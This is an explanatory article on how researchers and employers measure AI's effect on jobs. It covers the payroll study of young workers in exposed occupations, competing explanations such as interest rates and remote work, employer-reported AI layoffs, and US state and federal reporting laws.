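ADP runs payrolls for companies that employ more than 26 million Americans. The study's main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million of them a month, all full-time workers under 70. It includes only companies with records in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that ADP gaining or losing a customer isn't mistaken for hiring or layoffs.

Companies that survive tend to grow, and employment in the sample rose by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 3.1% in the official employer survey. When companies could enter and leave the sample, employment fell by 3.7%. The gap between exposed and less exposed young workers looks similar either way. The sample also has more large companies, more manufacturers and more people in exposed occupations than the economy as a whole.

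Job titles are missing for about 30% of workers. The researchers fill the gaps with the same worker's most recent title or, if there is none, the next one, and drop anyone they still can't classify. The overall pattern is similar without this step, but the estimates change. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds falls by 8% if the researchers fill in nothing, by 7% if they use only earlier titles, and by 12% if they also use later ones, as they do in their main results.

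Part of this may be because the data end in June 2026. Titles from later months can add workers to the count for November 2022, but not to the count for June 2026. That would lower measured growth in every occupation, and it would bias the comparison unless it affected exposed and less exposed occupations equally.

### From 11% and 10% to 19%

Brynjolfsson and colleagues rank occupations by GPT-4's 2023 task ratings and compare the two most exposed fifths with the other three. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% in the exposed group between November 2022 and June 2026 and grew by about 10% in the other:

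shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19%

Total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9%. The exposed group made up 57% of that employment at the start, so its losses lowered the total by about 6 percentage points, while growth in the other group raised it by about 4.

Nearly half of the 19% therefore comes from growth in the comparison group. The study's growth rates can also be used to calculate the shortfall against other groups:

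| Exposed workers aged 22 to 25 compared with | Growth of comparison | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Their own number in November 2022 | 0% | 11% |
| Everyone aged 22 to 25 | −1.9% | 9% |
| Everyone in the sample | +6.3% | 16% |
| Less exposed workers aged 22 to 25 | +10% | 19% |
| Exposed workers aged 35 to 49 | about +10% | 19% |

The last two rows are the most informative. Young people in exposed occupations fell behind both young people in less exposed occupations and workers in their forties in exposed occupations. Something that hurt all young people would have held back the less exposed ones too, and something that hurt everyone in exposed occupations would also have held back the older workers.

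However, the 19% doesn't measure the share of young people who lost work. Suppose an exposed group of occupations and a comparison group each employ 100 young people, and 10 who would have joined the exposed group take jobs in the comparison group instead. The groups end at 90 and 110, an 18% shortfall even though everyone is working. Each of those 10 people counts twice, once as a loss in the exposed group and once as growth in the comparison group. The near-stable total for 22- to 25-year-olds is compatible with a lot of this switching. But switching probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall, because every older age group grew over the same period.

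### Why earlier versions said 13% and 16%

The study's earlier headlines, 13% with data to July 2025 and 16% with data to September 2025, came from a different calculation. It compared exposed and less exposed young workers inside the same company in the same month. An invented example with two companies shows what this does:

| | Exposed young workers | Less exposed young workers |
|---|---|---|
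| Software company | 80 → 72 | 20 → 18 |
| Care company | 20 → 22 | 80 → 88 |
| Total | 100 → 94 | 100 → 106 |

The totals give a shortfall of 11%. But the software company cut both groups by 10% and the care company expanded both by 10%, so the shortfall inside each company is zero. The within-company method removes the effect of anything that affects a whole company, such as a fall in technology spending. It would also remove a real effect of AI if, for example, a translation agency lost its customers to chatbots and cut both groups by the same percentage.

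The 13%, 16% and 19% figures therefore don't form a single series. By the simpler measure, the shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, an increase of 4 points rather than the 6 between 13% and 19%.

The within-company estimates have become weaker since the researchers improved the table that matches ADP's occupation codes to exposure scores and began filling in missing titles. Under the first version's rules for including companies, the gap for the most exposed fifth is now 5.3 log points and not statistically significant, down from 11.7 in the first version. For the next fifth it is 12.8 log points, slightly more than before. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, acknowledge that this sensitivity raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused. The larger decline in the second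 most exposed group is also awkward for an AI explanation, though exposure scores may not be precise enough to rank two neighbouring groups.

### Adding controls

A control is a characteristic that researchers hold constant to compare occupations that are alike in that respect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add several controls, this time comparing only the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. The table shows the percentage-point difference in employment growth between these two groups for 22- to 25-year-olds, at companies with continuous records since 2018 and since 2021.

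| Control | Since 2018 | Since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Share of job postings offering remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 | −17.1 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| Interest rates, remote postings and degrees together | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Most of the controls hardly change the estimate. Excluding computer occupations also leaves it about the same, and excluding technology companies shrinks it only slightly, so the decline isn't confined to coders. With five other exposure scores, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth falls by 10% to 13%.

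The college share is different. It cuts the estimate by half in one sample and by more than two thirds in the other.

### Education as a confounder or a mechanism

A second invented example shows how a control can halve a gap. Here most exposed workers are in graduate occupations and most less exposed workers are not:

| | Share of exposed workers | Growth if exposed | Share of less exposed workers | Growth if less exposed |
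|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate occupations | 80% | −12% | 20% | −4% |
| Other occupations | 20% | +2% | 80% | +10% |
| All | 100% | −9.2% | 100% | +7.2% |

The overall gap is 16.4 points, but only 8 points within each type of occupation. The rest arises because graduate occupations did worse regardless of their exposure.

Whether 16.4 or 8 is the better estimate of AI's effect depends on why graduate occupations did worse. If the pandemic disrupted schooling and left recent graduates less prepared, then education is a confounder, something that affects employment and is correlated with exposure, and the smaller figure is right. But generative AI may be especially good at the formal, written-down knowledge that colleges teach. In that case, education is part of how AI affects jobs, and controlling for it removes some of the effect researchers want to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues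 treat the two estimates, −18 and −9 points, as the ends of a range.

Splitting occupations by their share of workers with degrees gives some evidence for both AI and damaged college education as the cause. Where at most 30% of workers have degrees, the most exposed occupations shrank and the least exposed grew, and this divergence extends to workers up to age 30. Damaged college education can't easily explain that. Where at least 70% have degrees, employment of young workers fell overall, with only small differences between more and less exposed occupations. If AI were the main cause, the more exposed graduate jobs should have done clearly worse. The small differences therefore favour the education explanation, unless exposure scores are too crude to rank one professional job against another.

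The data are inconclusive because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has a college share above 35%. That leaves no barely exposed graduate jobs to compare with highly exposed ones, so the regression has to rely on occupations with middling exposure, which makes its estimate less certain. The 95% interval around −9.1 runs from about −19.5 to +1.3, which includes both zero and the estimate without controls.

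The researchers also tested the idea about formal knowledge directly, by having an AI model rate about 7,500 job titles on how much each depends on knowledge from textbooks and how much on knowledge from practice. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in jobs that depend on textbook knowledge, but the relationship is not significant once the researchers control for the college share, so the test adds little to what education already showed.

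Records of how people use Claude are more helpful. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 points lower for each standard deviation increase in use that automates tasks, and this association weakens with age. Use that assists workers has no significant association with employment growth for young workers and a small positive one for workers over 40. Neither the pandemic's effect on schooling nor interest rates would obviously produce this pattern. But occupations with many easily automated tasks may have been losing junior jobs for reasons that predate AI.

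### Payroll records and the national survey

The American Community Survey covers the whole country, so researchers can use it to check whether the payroll result holds outside ADP's customers, though its data so far run only to 2024. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth, by 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the survey. The survey estimate's 95% interval runs from −5.5 to +1.1 points, which includes zero and excludes the payroll figure.

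Differences in whom the sources cover explain little of this. Limiting the survey to full-time employees, as in the payroll data, gives a gap of 1.9 points. Splitting that comparison by sector is more revealing:

| Sector | Payroll gap | Survey gap | Survey's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 | −35.3 to −7.2 |
| Goods production | −3.7 | +5.7 | −2.3 to +13.6 |
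| Trade, transport and utilities | −10.9 | −4.9 | −14.2 to +4.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 | +10.4 to +38.6 |
| Leisure and other services | −8.0 | −1.5 | −14.1 to +11.1 |

The sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where exposed young workers fell more than 20 points behind. These services employ 34% of the young workers in the payroll sample but only about 22% nationally. This difference in sector mix explains only a small part of the discrepancy, because weighting the payroll gaps by the survey's sector shares still gives an average of about −11 points.

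Most of the disagreement between the payroll data and the survey comes from education, health and public administration, mainly from the comparison group of least exposed workers. In these sectors, employment of the most exposed young workers grew by 7% in the payroll data and 13% in the survey. Employment of the least exposed grew by 15% in the payroll data but fell by 12% in the survey. The Census Bureau's new population controls may explain part of this difference, because plain counts of survey respondents show growth of about 5% for the least exposed.

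Two very different sources show a large gap in white-collar services, so the evidence for it is fairly strong. The evidence that young exposed workers across the whole economy are 19% behind is much weaker. If people whom ADP's customers didn't hire found similar jobs at smaller or newer companies, the payroll sample would show a loss that didn't occur in the country overall.

### The effect of a narrow age band

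The choice of ages 22 to 25 also affects the result, because this group shrinks automatically when hiring stops. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), both economists at Google, illustrate this with a hypothetical occupation that has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and hires and dismisses nobody for a year. Once everyone is a year older, there are no 22-year-olds, so the 22–25 group has lost one of its four ages and 25% of its workers. The 26–30 group loses its 30-year-olds but gains the people who were 25, so it stays the same size.

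A wider band would make the same freeze look milder:

| Age band | Year-groups before | Year-groups after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | 4 | 3 | −25% |
| 22–30 | 9 | 8 | −11% |
| 22–40 | 19 | 18 | −5% |
| 26–30 | 5 | 5 | 0% |

Any hiring freeze, whether or not AI caused it, lowers employment among only the youngest workers. Steady employment among older workers is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that something affected young workers specifically.

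A hiring freeze that hit all occupations equally could still create a gap between exposed and less exposed ones. Suppose people enter an exposed occupation at 22 and a less exposed one at 18, and both stop hiring for a year. In the less exposed occupation, the 21-year-olds turn 22 and replace the workers who turn 26, so the 22–25 age group doesn't shrink. In the exposed occupation, nobody replaces the workers who turn 26, so the same age group shrinks by 25%.

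Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer two checks. The divergence also appears among jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, although the latter sample is small. In both cases people enter exposed and less exposed jobs at more similar ages, so different entry ages are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The checks don't rule out the other possibility, that exposed occupations cut hiring more than others for a reason unrelated to AI.

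Job postings could help show whether employers were turning away from junior staff in particular. Iscenko and Curto Millet find that in the most exposed occupations junior and senior postings have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. But a study of four countries finds that a smaller share of postings in exposed occupations is now for people with three years' experience or less. The two studies define "junior" differently. The first infers seniority from job titles and descriptions, while the second uses the years of experience an employer asks for.

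### Which month to start from

November 2022 is the natural baseline for a study of ChatGPT, but the preceding few years were unusual for exposed occupations. Office workers could work from home during the pandemic, while restaurants and shops closed. In payroll data from companies with records since 2018, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points on the same measure.

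| Baseline | Relative change by June 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 average | about −17 points |
| Mid-2020 | about −30 points |
| November 2022 | about −18 points |

By November 2022 the pandemic gain had disappeared, so using that month as the baseline gives almost the same result as using one from before the pandemic. The researchers argue that a return to normal would have stopped then, but the decline continued for more than three years.

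That is a good argument against the pandemic boom as the sole cause, but a weaker one for ChatGPT as a cause. The relative position of exposed young workers fell by about 13 points in the two and a half years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and by about 18 in the three and a half years after, or roughly 5 points a year in both periods. If AI took over from the pandemic as the cause, the average pace of decline did not change. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, also date the start of the deterioration to before the release.

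### Interest rates and job postings

Iscenko and Curto Millet think higher interest rates are the most plausible explanation. Using 238 million US job postings, they find that vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of that year. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022. Employment would fall later, as people left and companies didn't replace them.

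Their case against AI as the cause rests on how long companies take to adopt new software. Almost half of the fall in young employment in software engineering and customer service had happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not let companies build ChatGPT into their own systems until March 2023, and it launched a version with corporate security guarantees that August. At the end of that year, fewer than 10% of large businesses even planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months.

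They also argue that exposed jobs are concentrated in industries sensitive to borrowing costs. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. Postings for exposed occupations also dropped more in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the reason.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that the occupations most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and has little exposure to AI. They find larger falls in exposed occupations whether or not the jobs are sensitive to rates.

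Both sides cite the same 2020 study, by Zens, Böck and Zörner. Iscenko and Curto Millet use its finding that interest-rate changes affect workers in easily automated tasks more, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use its estimates for each occupation. Those estimates come from before 2020, reflect mainly industries that produce goods, and don't separate young workers from old. A control built on them may miss the effect of technology companies losing access to cheap funding in 2022, so the nearly unchanged estimate in the table of controls doesn't rule out that effect.

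The two sides partly agree on timing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the decline becomes significant only in 2024 once they compare workers within companies, and that the earlier fall probably had other causes, at least in part. That later date fits the speed of AI adoption better and matches the start of the decline in Sweden. Interest rates stabilised and then fell while the gap kept widening until mid-2026, so rates most plausibly explain a good part of the early decline but little of the recent one.

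### Remote work

Another possible explanation is working from home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that it makes junior staff harder to supervise and slower to learn, so companies prefer to hire people who already know the job. The paper cites research in which engineers who sat near their colleagues received 18.3% more feedback.

Lambert and Schindler use data on 243 million new hires from online résumés and 407 million job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. According to Fortune (2026), the junior share of new hires is now 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries. The economist David Deming notes in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the relative decline began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release.

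The effects of AI and remote work are hard to tell apart because jobs people can do at home are mostly jobs AI can help with. Across occupations, the scores for remote work and AI exposure have a rank correlation of 0.77. Software developers rank near the top on both scores and janitors near the bottom on both, so neither occupation helps to separate the two explanations. Only occupations that rank differently on the two scores help, such as therapists, who can work remotely but have relatively low AI exposure, or bank tellers and receptionists, who have relatively high AI exposure but mostly can't work remotely.

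When Lambert and Schindler test each score alone, AI and remote work look equally harmful. When they include both in one regression, the remote-work effect remains, while the AI effect shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find the opposite when they repeat the test with payroll data. The table shows the change in the junior share of new hires from 2019 to 2025, in percentage points per standard deviation of exposure.

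| | AI exposure | Remote work |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé data, each alone | about −2.5 | about −2.5 |
| Résumé data, together | often near zero | similar to alone |
| Payroll data, each alone | −1.06 | −0.32 |
| Payroll data, together | −1.52 | +0.59 |

Different samples may explain the reversal, since not everyone has an online résumé and ADP's customers are larger than average. The studies also define "junior" differently. Lambert and Schindler use the seniority of the position, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the worker's age, so a 35-year-old who retrains and takes an entry-level job counts as junior only in Lambert and Schindler's study.

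The payroll result also depends on its baseline year. In the joint test, the AI estimate for 2018 is 0.59 points below 2019, so 2019 was an unusually good year for young hires in exposed occupations. The decline by 2025 is 1.52 points when measured from 2019 but 0.93 when measured from 2018. The estimate for 2022, almost all of which came before ChatGPT, is 0.64 points below 2019.

Lambert and Schindler have one piece of evidence that doesn't rely on exposure scores. They match companies with similar mixes of occupations and find that those advertising remote or hybrid jobs in 2021–22 hired relatively fewer juniors in 2023–25. Job advertisements are a better measure of remote work than a score for what could be done at home, but companies that embraced remote work were also more likely to adopt generative AI later. Deming's essay suggests that this is because remote work broke junior jobs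 into separate written tasks, which were easier to automate. If so, the remote work and AI explanations partly overlap, and there is no correct way for a regression to divide the decline between them.

In occupations that people can't do from home, young workers' employment in the payroll data also grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher. This is the best evidence that remote work doesn't explain the whole difference. But these occupations include many clerks and tellers, whose jobs older software was already eroding.

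### National totals and hiring in Canada

A large gap among young workers can exist without a visible change in national employment. According to Iscenko and Curto Millet, a 2025 study from the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no discernible break in aggregate US employment trends since ChatGPT's release. The payroll study also found no widespread displacement. Employment across all ages in its most exposed fifth grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

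The Yale and payroll results can both be right because young workers in exposed occupations are a small share of total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than 10% of the payroll sample, and 57% of them started in exposed occupations. If that exposed group had grown by 10% instead of shrinking by 11%, total employment would be at most about 1.2% higher after three and a half years. A change that small is hard to detect among the other changes in national employment. The Yale result is therefore good evidence against mass displacement but provides little evidence about graduates.

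Canadian data show why studies need to examine the comparison group as well as the jobs exposed to AI. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little AI exposure, according to Head Topics's *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Weak hiring, rather than layoffs, accounts for more than 89% of the recent rise in Canadian youth unemployment, according to the Centre for the Study of Living Standards (CSLS, 2026).

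As with the French hiring figures, the part of the fall that both groups share needs an explanation other than AI, such as a weak economy, unless AI also reduced hiring in the less exposed jobs. In that case, the comparison would understate AI's effect.

### A negative estimate alongside faster growth

Some studies compare differences between groups instead of the groups themselves, and their results are easy to misread. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (October 2026) covers nine broad occupation groups in 27 European countries from 2019 to 2024. It tests whether exposed occupations do worse when people with AI skills make up a larger share of a country's hiring. Economists call this an interaction because it measures how the effect of exposure changes with AI hiring.

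The estimated interaction is negative in all six versions, from −0.34 to −1.69, even though the most exposed third of occupations grew fastest in both 2017–20 and 2023–25. The negative estimates therefore don't show that exposed occupations are shrinking or growing more slowly than others.

An invented example shows how both can be true:

| | Growth in exposed occupations | Growth in other occupations | Difference |
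|---|---|---|---|
| Country with much AI hiring | 3% | 2% | +1 |
| Country with little AI hiring | 4% | 1% | +3 |

Exposed occupations grow faster in both countries, but by 2 points less where AI hiring is higher, so the interaction is −2. The actual regression also subtracts each occupation's usual growth in each country and its average growth across Europe in each year. This removes the faster growth of exposed occupations and leaves only departures from it.

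The negative sign is weak evidence, because only one of the six versions is statistically significant under the method better suited to a small number of countries. Dropping 14 extreme values out of 1,458 also nearly halves the main estimate.

The AI-hiring index creates another problem because it is a ratio, so it can rise when total hiring falls. If a country hires 1,000 people with AI skills in both years while total hiring falls from 100,000 to 90,000, the index rises by about 11%. If exposed occupations are also the first to stop growing when companies cut back, they will do worse just as the index rises. The interaction would then be negative even if AI had displaced nobody.

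## Who decides that AI caused a job loss

Comparing occupations exposed to AI with others can show that one group fell behind, but not why a particular employer cut a job. Three American sources rely instead on employers' own reports, and their results differ widely. One counts more than 140,000 job cuts linked to AI so far in 2026, another recorded none in its first year, and in the third nearly all firms report that AI has not changed their headcount.

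### Announced job cuts

The best-known count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago company that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. Each month it adds up the job cuts US employers have announced and sorts them by the reasons the employers gave, which have included AI since 2023. The figures below come from Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*, CME Group (2026), and Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

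| 2026 | All announced cuts | Cuts citing AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

In the first 11 months of 2025, employers cited AI for 54,694 cuts, or 4.7% of the total. The number has since grown by 160%, but the share has grown faster because other cuts have fallen. The 2025 total was unusually high, partly because of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) attributes 293,753 of that year's cuts to it. Even if AI cuts had stayed at 54,694 in 2026, the fall in the total would have raised their share to about 8%.

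A few large announcements can move the monthly figure a lot. In November 2026, Procter & Gamble said that by 2030 it would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs, partly because of AI. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, up from 2,304 a year earlier, and cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, rose from 1,380 to 15,790. Procter & Gamble's plan probably explains much of November's increase.

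That plan also shows how announced cuts differ from completed layoffs. The company has about four years to carry it out, may do so partly by not replacing people who leave, and could change the plan. News reports often treat the two as the same. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, for example, describes the November total as jobs that employers "shed".

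Employers often have several reasons for a cut, but Challenger appears to record only one. Human Resources Director adds November's 20,992 AI cuts to the 25,107 that employers blamed on market and economic conditions to get 61% of the month's total. That sum is valid only if no cut is counted in both groups. Suppose a company cuts 1,000 jobs, 300 because of AI and 700 because of weak sales. The AI count would rise by either 1,000 or zero, depending on which reason Challenger recorded.

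The count also leaves out unannounced cuts, which are the great majority. US employers laid off or discharged 1.8 million people in December 2025. At that rate, they would lay off or discharge about 20 million in 11 months. All the cuts in Challenger's count for 2026 would equal about 3.5% of that number, and the cuts for which employers cited AI would equal about 0.7%.

### The question on New York's layoff notices

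The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act and similar state laws require American employers to warn workers and the government before some large layoffs. In March 2025, New York added a question to its notice form. According to the National Law Review, employers must say whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs and, if so, name the technology.

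More than 160 companies filed notices in about the first year, and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation. Giella notes that either AI isn't driving layoffs or employers aren't reporting the reason accurately.

Many layoffs require no notice. The federal law covers employers with at least 100 employees that lay off at least 50 people at one location, while New York's law covers employers with at least 50 employees, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025). *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) defines a mass layoff in New York as one affecting at least 25 full-time employees who make up at least 33% of the site, or at least 250 regardless of their share of the workforce. An employer with 600 full-time employees at a site could dismiss 190 of them without meeting either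 test, because 190 is below 250 and only 32% of the site.

If 2% of these companies had cut jobs because of technology and all had answered honestly, there would be only about a 4% chance (0.98 to the power of 160) that none of the 160 reported such cuts. So probably either the true share is below 2% or some companies did not answer honestly. A low share of companies could still be compatible with Challenger's figures, which count jobs rather than companies, because a few very large employers could account for most AI cuts.

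But the New York question covers more than AI, so a zero means that none of the companies attributed a layoff to warehouse robots, self-service tills or ordinary office software either. Employers have cut jobs because of such technology for decades, so it would be surprising if none of these 160 had. Some probably leave the box empty whatever the cause. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, argues that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts.

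### The Census Bureau's question about headcount

The Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. In 2025, it added questions about whether AI is increasing or decreasing their overall employment, according to CRS. In the Census Bureau results Goldschlag summarised in 2026, more than 95% of firms reported no change.

Unlike the others, this approach reaches firms that have not announced layoffs and lets them report that AI has added jobs. However, it counts firms rather than jobs. Suppose that 96 of 100 firms report no change, three small ones each hire one person because of AI, and one large one cuts 500 jobs. Three times as many firms report an increase as a decrease, but employment has fallen by 497.

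Hires can also offset job losses within a firm, as they do in industry totals, so a firm that replaces support agents with programmers can accurately answer "no change". CRS adds that the survey has a lower response rate than the main federal employment surveys, so the results depend more on which firms reply.

The last row of the table below applies each method to the invented support team that shrinks from 100 people to 90 because the company doesn't replace everyone who leaves.

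| | Challenger | New York notices | Census question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Announced job cuts | Employers filing notices | Firms |
| Coverage | Publicly announced cuts, nationwide | Large layoffs by employers with at least 50 staff | A sample of US businesses |
| Test | Employer gives AI as the reason | Technology or automation contributed | AI raised or lowered headcount |
| Result | 142,393 cuts, January to November 2026 | None in the first year | Over 95% report no change |
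| Support team | Counted only if announced | Not counted | At most, one firm reporting a decrease |

### Why employers might exaggerate or hide AI's role

"AI-washing" means overstating AI's part in business decisions. CRS describes the suspicion that companies blame AI for layoffs to look innovative, when the real causes are slow sales, earlier over-hiring or changes in government policy.

The most direct evidence comes from a Resume.org survey of 1,000 US hiring managers, cited in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026). In it, 59% admitted emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". This shows that the motive is common, but it doesn't show how many of the explanations were false, because a manager can emphasise a reason that is also true.

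Labour market data are weaker evidence of exaggeration than they seem. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market data company Lightcast, says that the data do not show AI replacing workers en masse. But the AI job cuts announced in 2026 amount to less than 0.1% of US jobs. Even if they were all carried out in full and caused entirely by AI, they would be hard to see in national employment figures.

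The California claims study by Hyman and colleagues offers some evidence that AI was not just an excuse. When six large employers publicly linked mass layoffs to AI, the resulting benefit claims came disproportionately from workers in occupations exposed to AI. If AI had been only an excuse, the cuts could have affected any kind of job. However, a technology company that had hired too many programmers during the pandemic would also dismiss mostly exposed workers, so the pattern doesn't prove that AI was the cause.

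Employers also have reasons to play down AI's role. CRS suggests that they may want to avoid staff opposition to the technology, or fear encouraging proposals to tax its adoption. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) identified reluctance to admit AI job cuts as an obstacle to New York's rule two months before the question appeared on the form. No employer has answered yes since then, which is consistent with such reluctance but is only indirect evidence of it, because nobody has established the true cause of each layoff.

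The two motives can affect the same company. A chief executive who presents a layoff to investors has reason to mention AI, while the lawyer who completes the state's form has reason not to. Challenger's count may therefore be too high and New York's too low. Researchers could learn more from comparing what each company told investors and the state about the same layoff than from averaging the two counts.

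### What employers could not see about trade

Even honest employers can miss job losses from a particular cause. CRS illustrates this with the Mass Layoff Statistics, for which BLS asked employers why they had made large layoffs. From 2004 to 2011, employers attributed an average of 11,000 layoffs a year to moving work out of the United States. Later studies associated rising imports from China with the loss of about 76,000 US manufacturing jobs a year over the same period.

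It is tempting to conclude that employers reported only one in seven of the jobs lost to trade. But the two figures measure different things:

| | Employers' answers | Import studies |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs a year | 11,000 | 76,000 |
| What they measure | Layoffs | Lower employment, including through unfilled posts |
| Cause | Employer moved work abroad | Imports from China increased |
| Countries | Any | China only |
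| Industries | Not only manufacturing | Manufacturing only |
| Size of layoff | At least 50 benefit claims | Any |

The most important difference is the cause. A furniture maker that closes because shops have switched to cheaper Chinese tables has not moved any work abroad. If it tells BLS that it lost its customers, its answer is correct, and BLS is right to leave its workers out of the 11,000.

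Excluding small layoffs and unfilled posts lowers the employers' figure, while including all countries and industries raises it. The import studies also have to estimate what employment would have been without the extra imports, so they face the same problems with comparison groups as studies of AI. The ratio of seven to one is therefore not a rate of under-reporting, and there is no basis for multiplying Challenger's AI count by seven, which would give about 1 million lost jobs.

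The precedent still shows that a firm cannot see losses caused by other firms' choices. AI could cause such losses too. Suppose three translation agencies each employ 100 people. The first adopts AI, cuts its prices and wins enough business to keep all its staff. The second doesn't adopt AI and loses customers to the first. The third loses a large client that has started using a chatbot instead.

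| Agency | Staff before | Staff after | Honest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts AI | 100 | 100 | AI has not changed our headcount |
| Loses customers to a rival | 100 | 75 | We lost business to a competitor |
| Loses a client to a chatbot | 100 | 80 | Demand fell |

The agencies have lost 45 jobs because of AI, but a count based on their explanations would be zero. In Challenger's figures, the last two might appear under market and economic conditions, the most common reason for cuts in November 2026. An unknown number of those 25,107 cuts may therefore be due to AI.

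Employers can miss gains in the same way. If cheaper AI translation lets a small manufacturer start exporting and hire 10 people, it will probably attribute the hiring to its new foreign customers. Employers' explanations therefore leave out some of the jobs AI creates as well as some it eliminates, and the precedent doesn't show whether the net effect on jobs is larger or smaller than employers report.

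### Laws that would require employers to report

Legislators have responded to the lack of data by proposing that employers report AI's effects on jobs. California has gone furthest. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 951 on September 30, 2026, and Giella reports that it takes effect in July 2027. Employers will have to identify in their layoff notices the job functions that AI or other automated technology will take over, and the state will publish a quarterly summary.

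The bill's definition of an AI-related layoff changed in the legislature. In June, it covered layoffs of at least 50 workers "caused in whole" by AI or other automation. The version that became law covers those caused "in whole or in substantial part", according to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). If a company dismissed 60 people, 40 because AI now answered the queries they used to handle and 20 because sales fell, the June version would not have applied. The final law probably would, since AI caused two thirds of the layoffs. If AI caused only 10 of the 60, it would be harder to say whether that was a substantial part.

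Legislators also dropped a requirement that employers tell the state when AI led them to stop hiring for an occupation, and asked instead for a single report on hiring by January 2028. The quarterly summaries will therefore omit posts that employers leave unfilled, although the studies of young workers suggest that much of AI's effect may be on hiring. Even the dropped requirement would have missed most of these posts, because it applied only when hiring for a position ended permanently. It would not have covered the support team that went from 20 hires a year to 5.

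Small job cuts will also remain unreported. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law keeps its existing thresholds, so it covers only employers with at least 75 employees and, for mass layoffs, only cases with at least 50 dismissals within 30 days.

New York's AI Labor Information Act, which the legislature passed in June 2026, would go beyond layoff notices. It would require listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year how many people AI displaced, how many posts they left unfilled because of AI and how many jobs AI created, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). On August 27, the bill's sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it.

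Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced a federal proposal, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, in November 2025. Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Workplace AI When Federal, State Policies Clash* (2026) explains that employers would report every quarter how many people they had laid off because AI replaced or automated their job functions. The bill also covers hiring, unfilled roles and retraining. According to the Workplace Privacy Report, it would initially apply to listed companies and federal agencies, and the Labor Department could later add some private companies. Three members of the House introduced their own version in June 2026, but Congress had passed neither bill by early December. If neither passes before the congressional term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

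| Rule | What makes a job loss AI-related | Counts unfilled posts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notices | Technology or automation contributed | No | In force since March 2025 |
| Connecticut layoff notices | A connection to AI or other technological change | No | In force since October 2026 |
| California layoff notices | AI or automation caused it in whole or substantial part | No | In force from July 2027 |
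| New York annual reports | Displacement or an unfilled post because of AI | Yes | Awaiting signature on August 27, 2026 |
| Federal quarterly reports | AI replaced or automated job functions | Yes | Before Congress |

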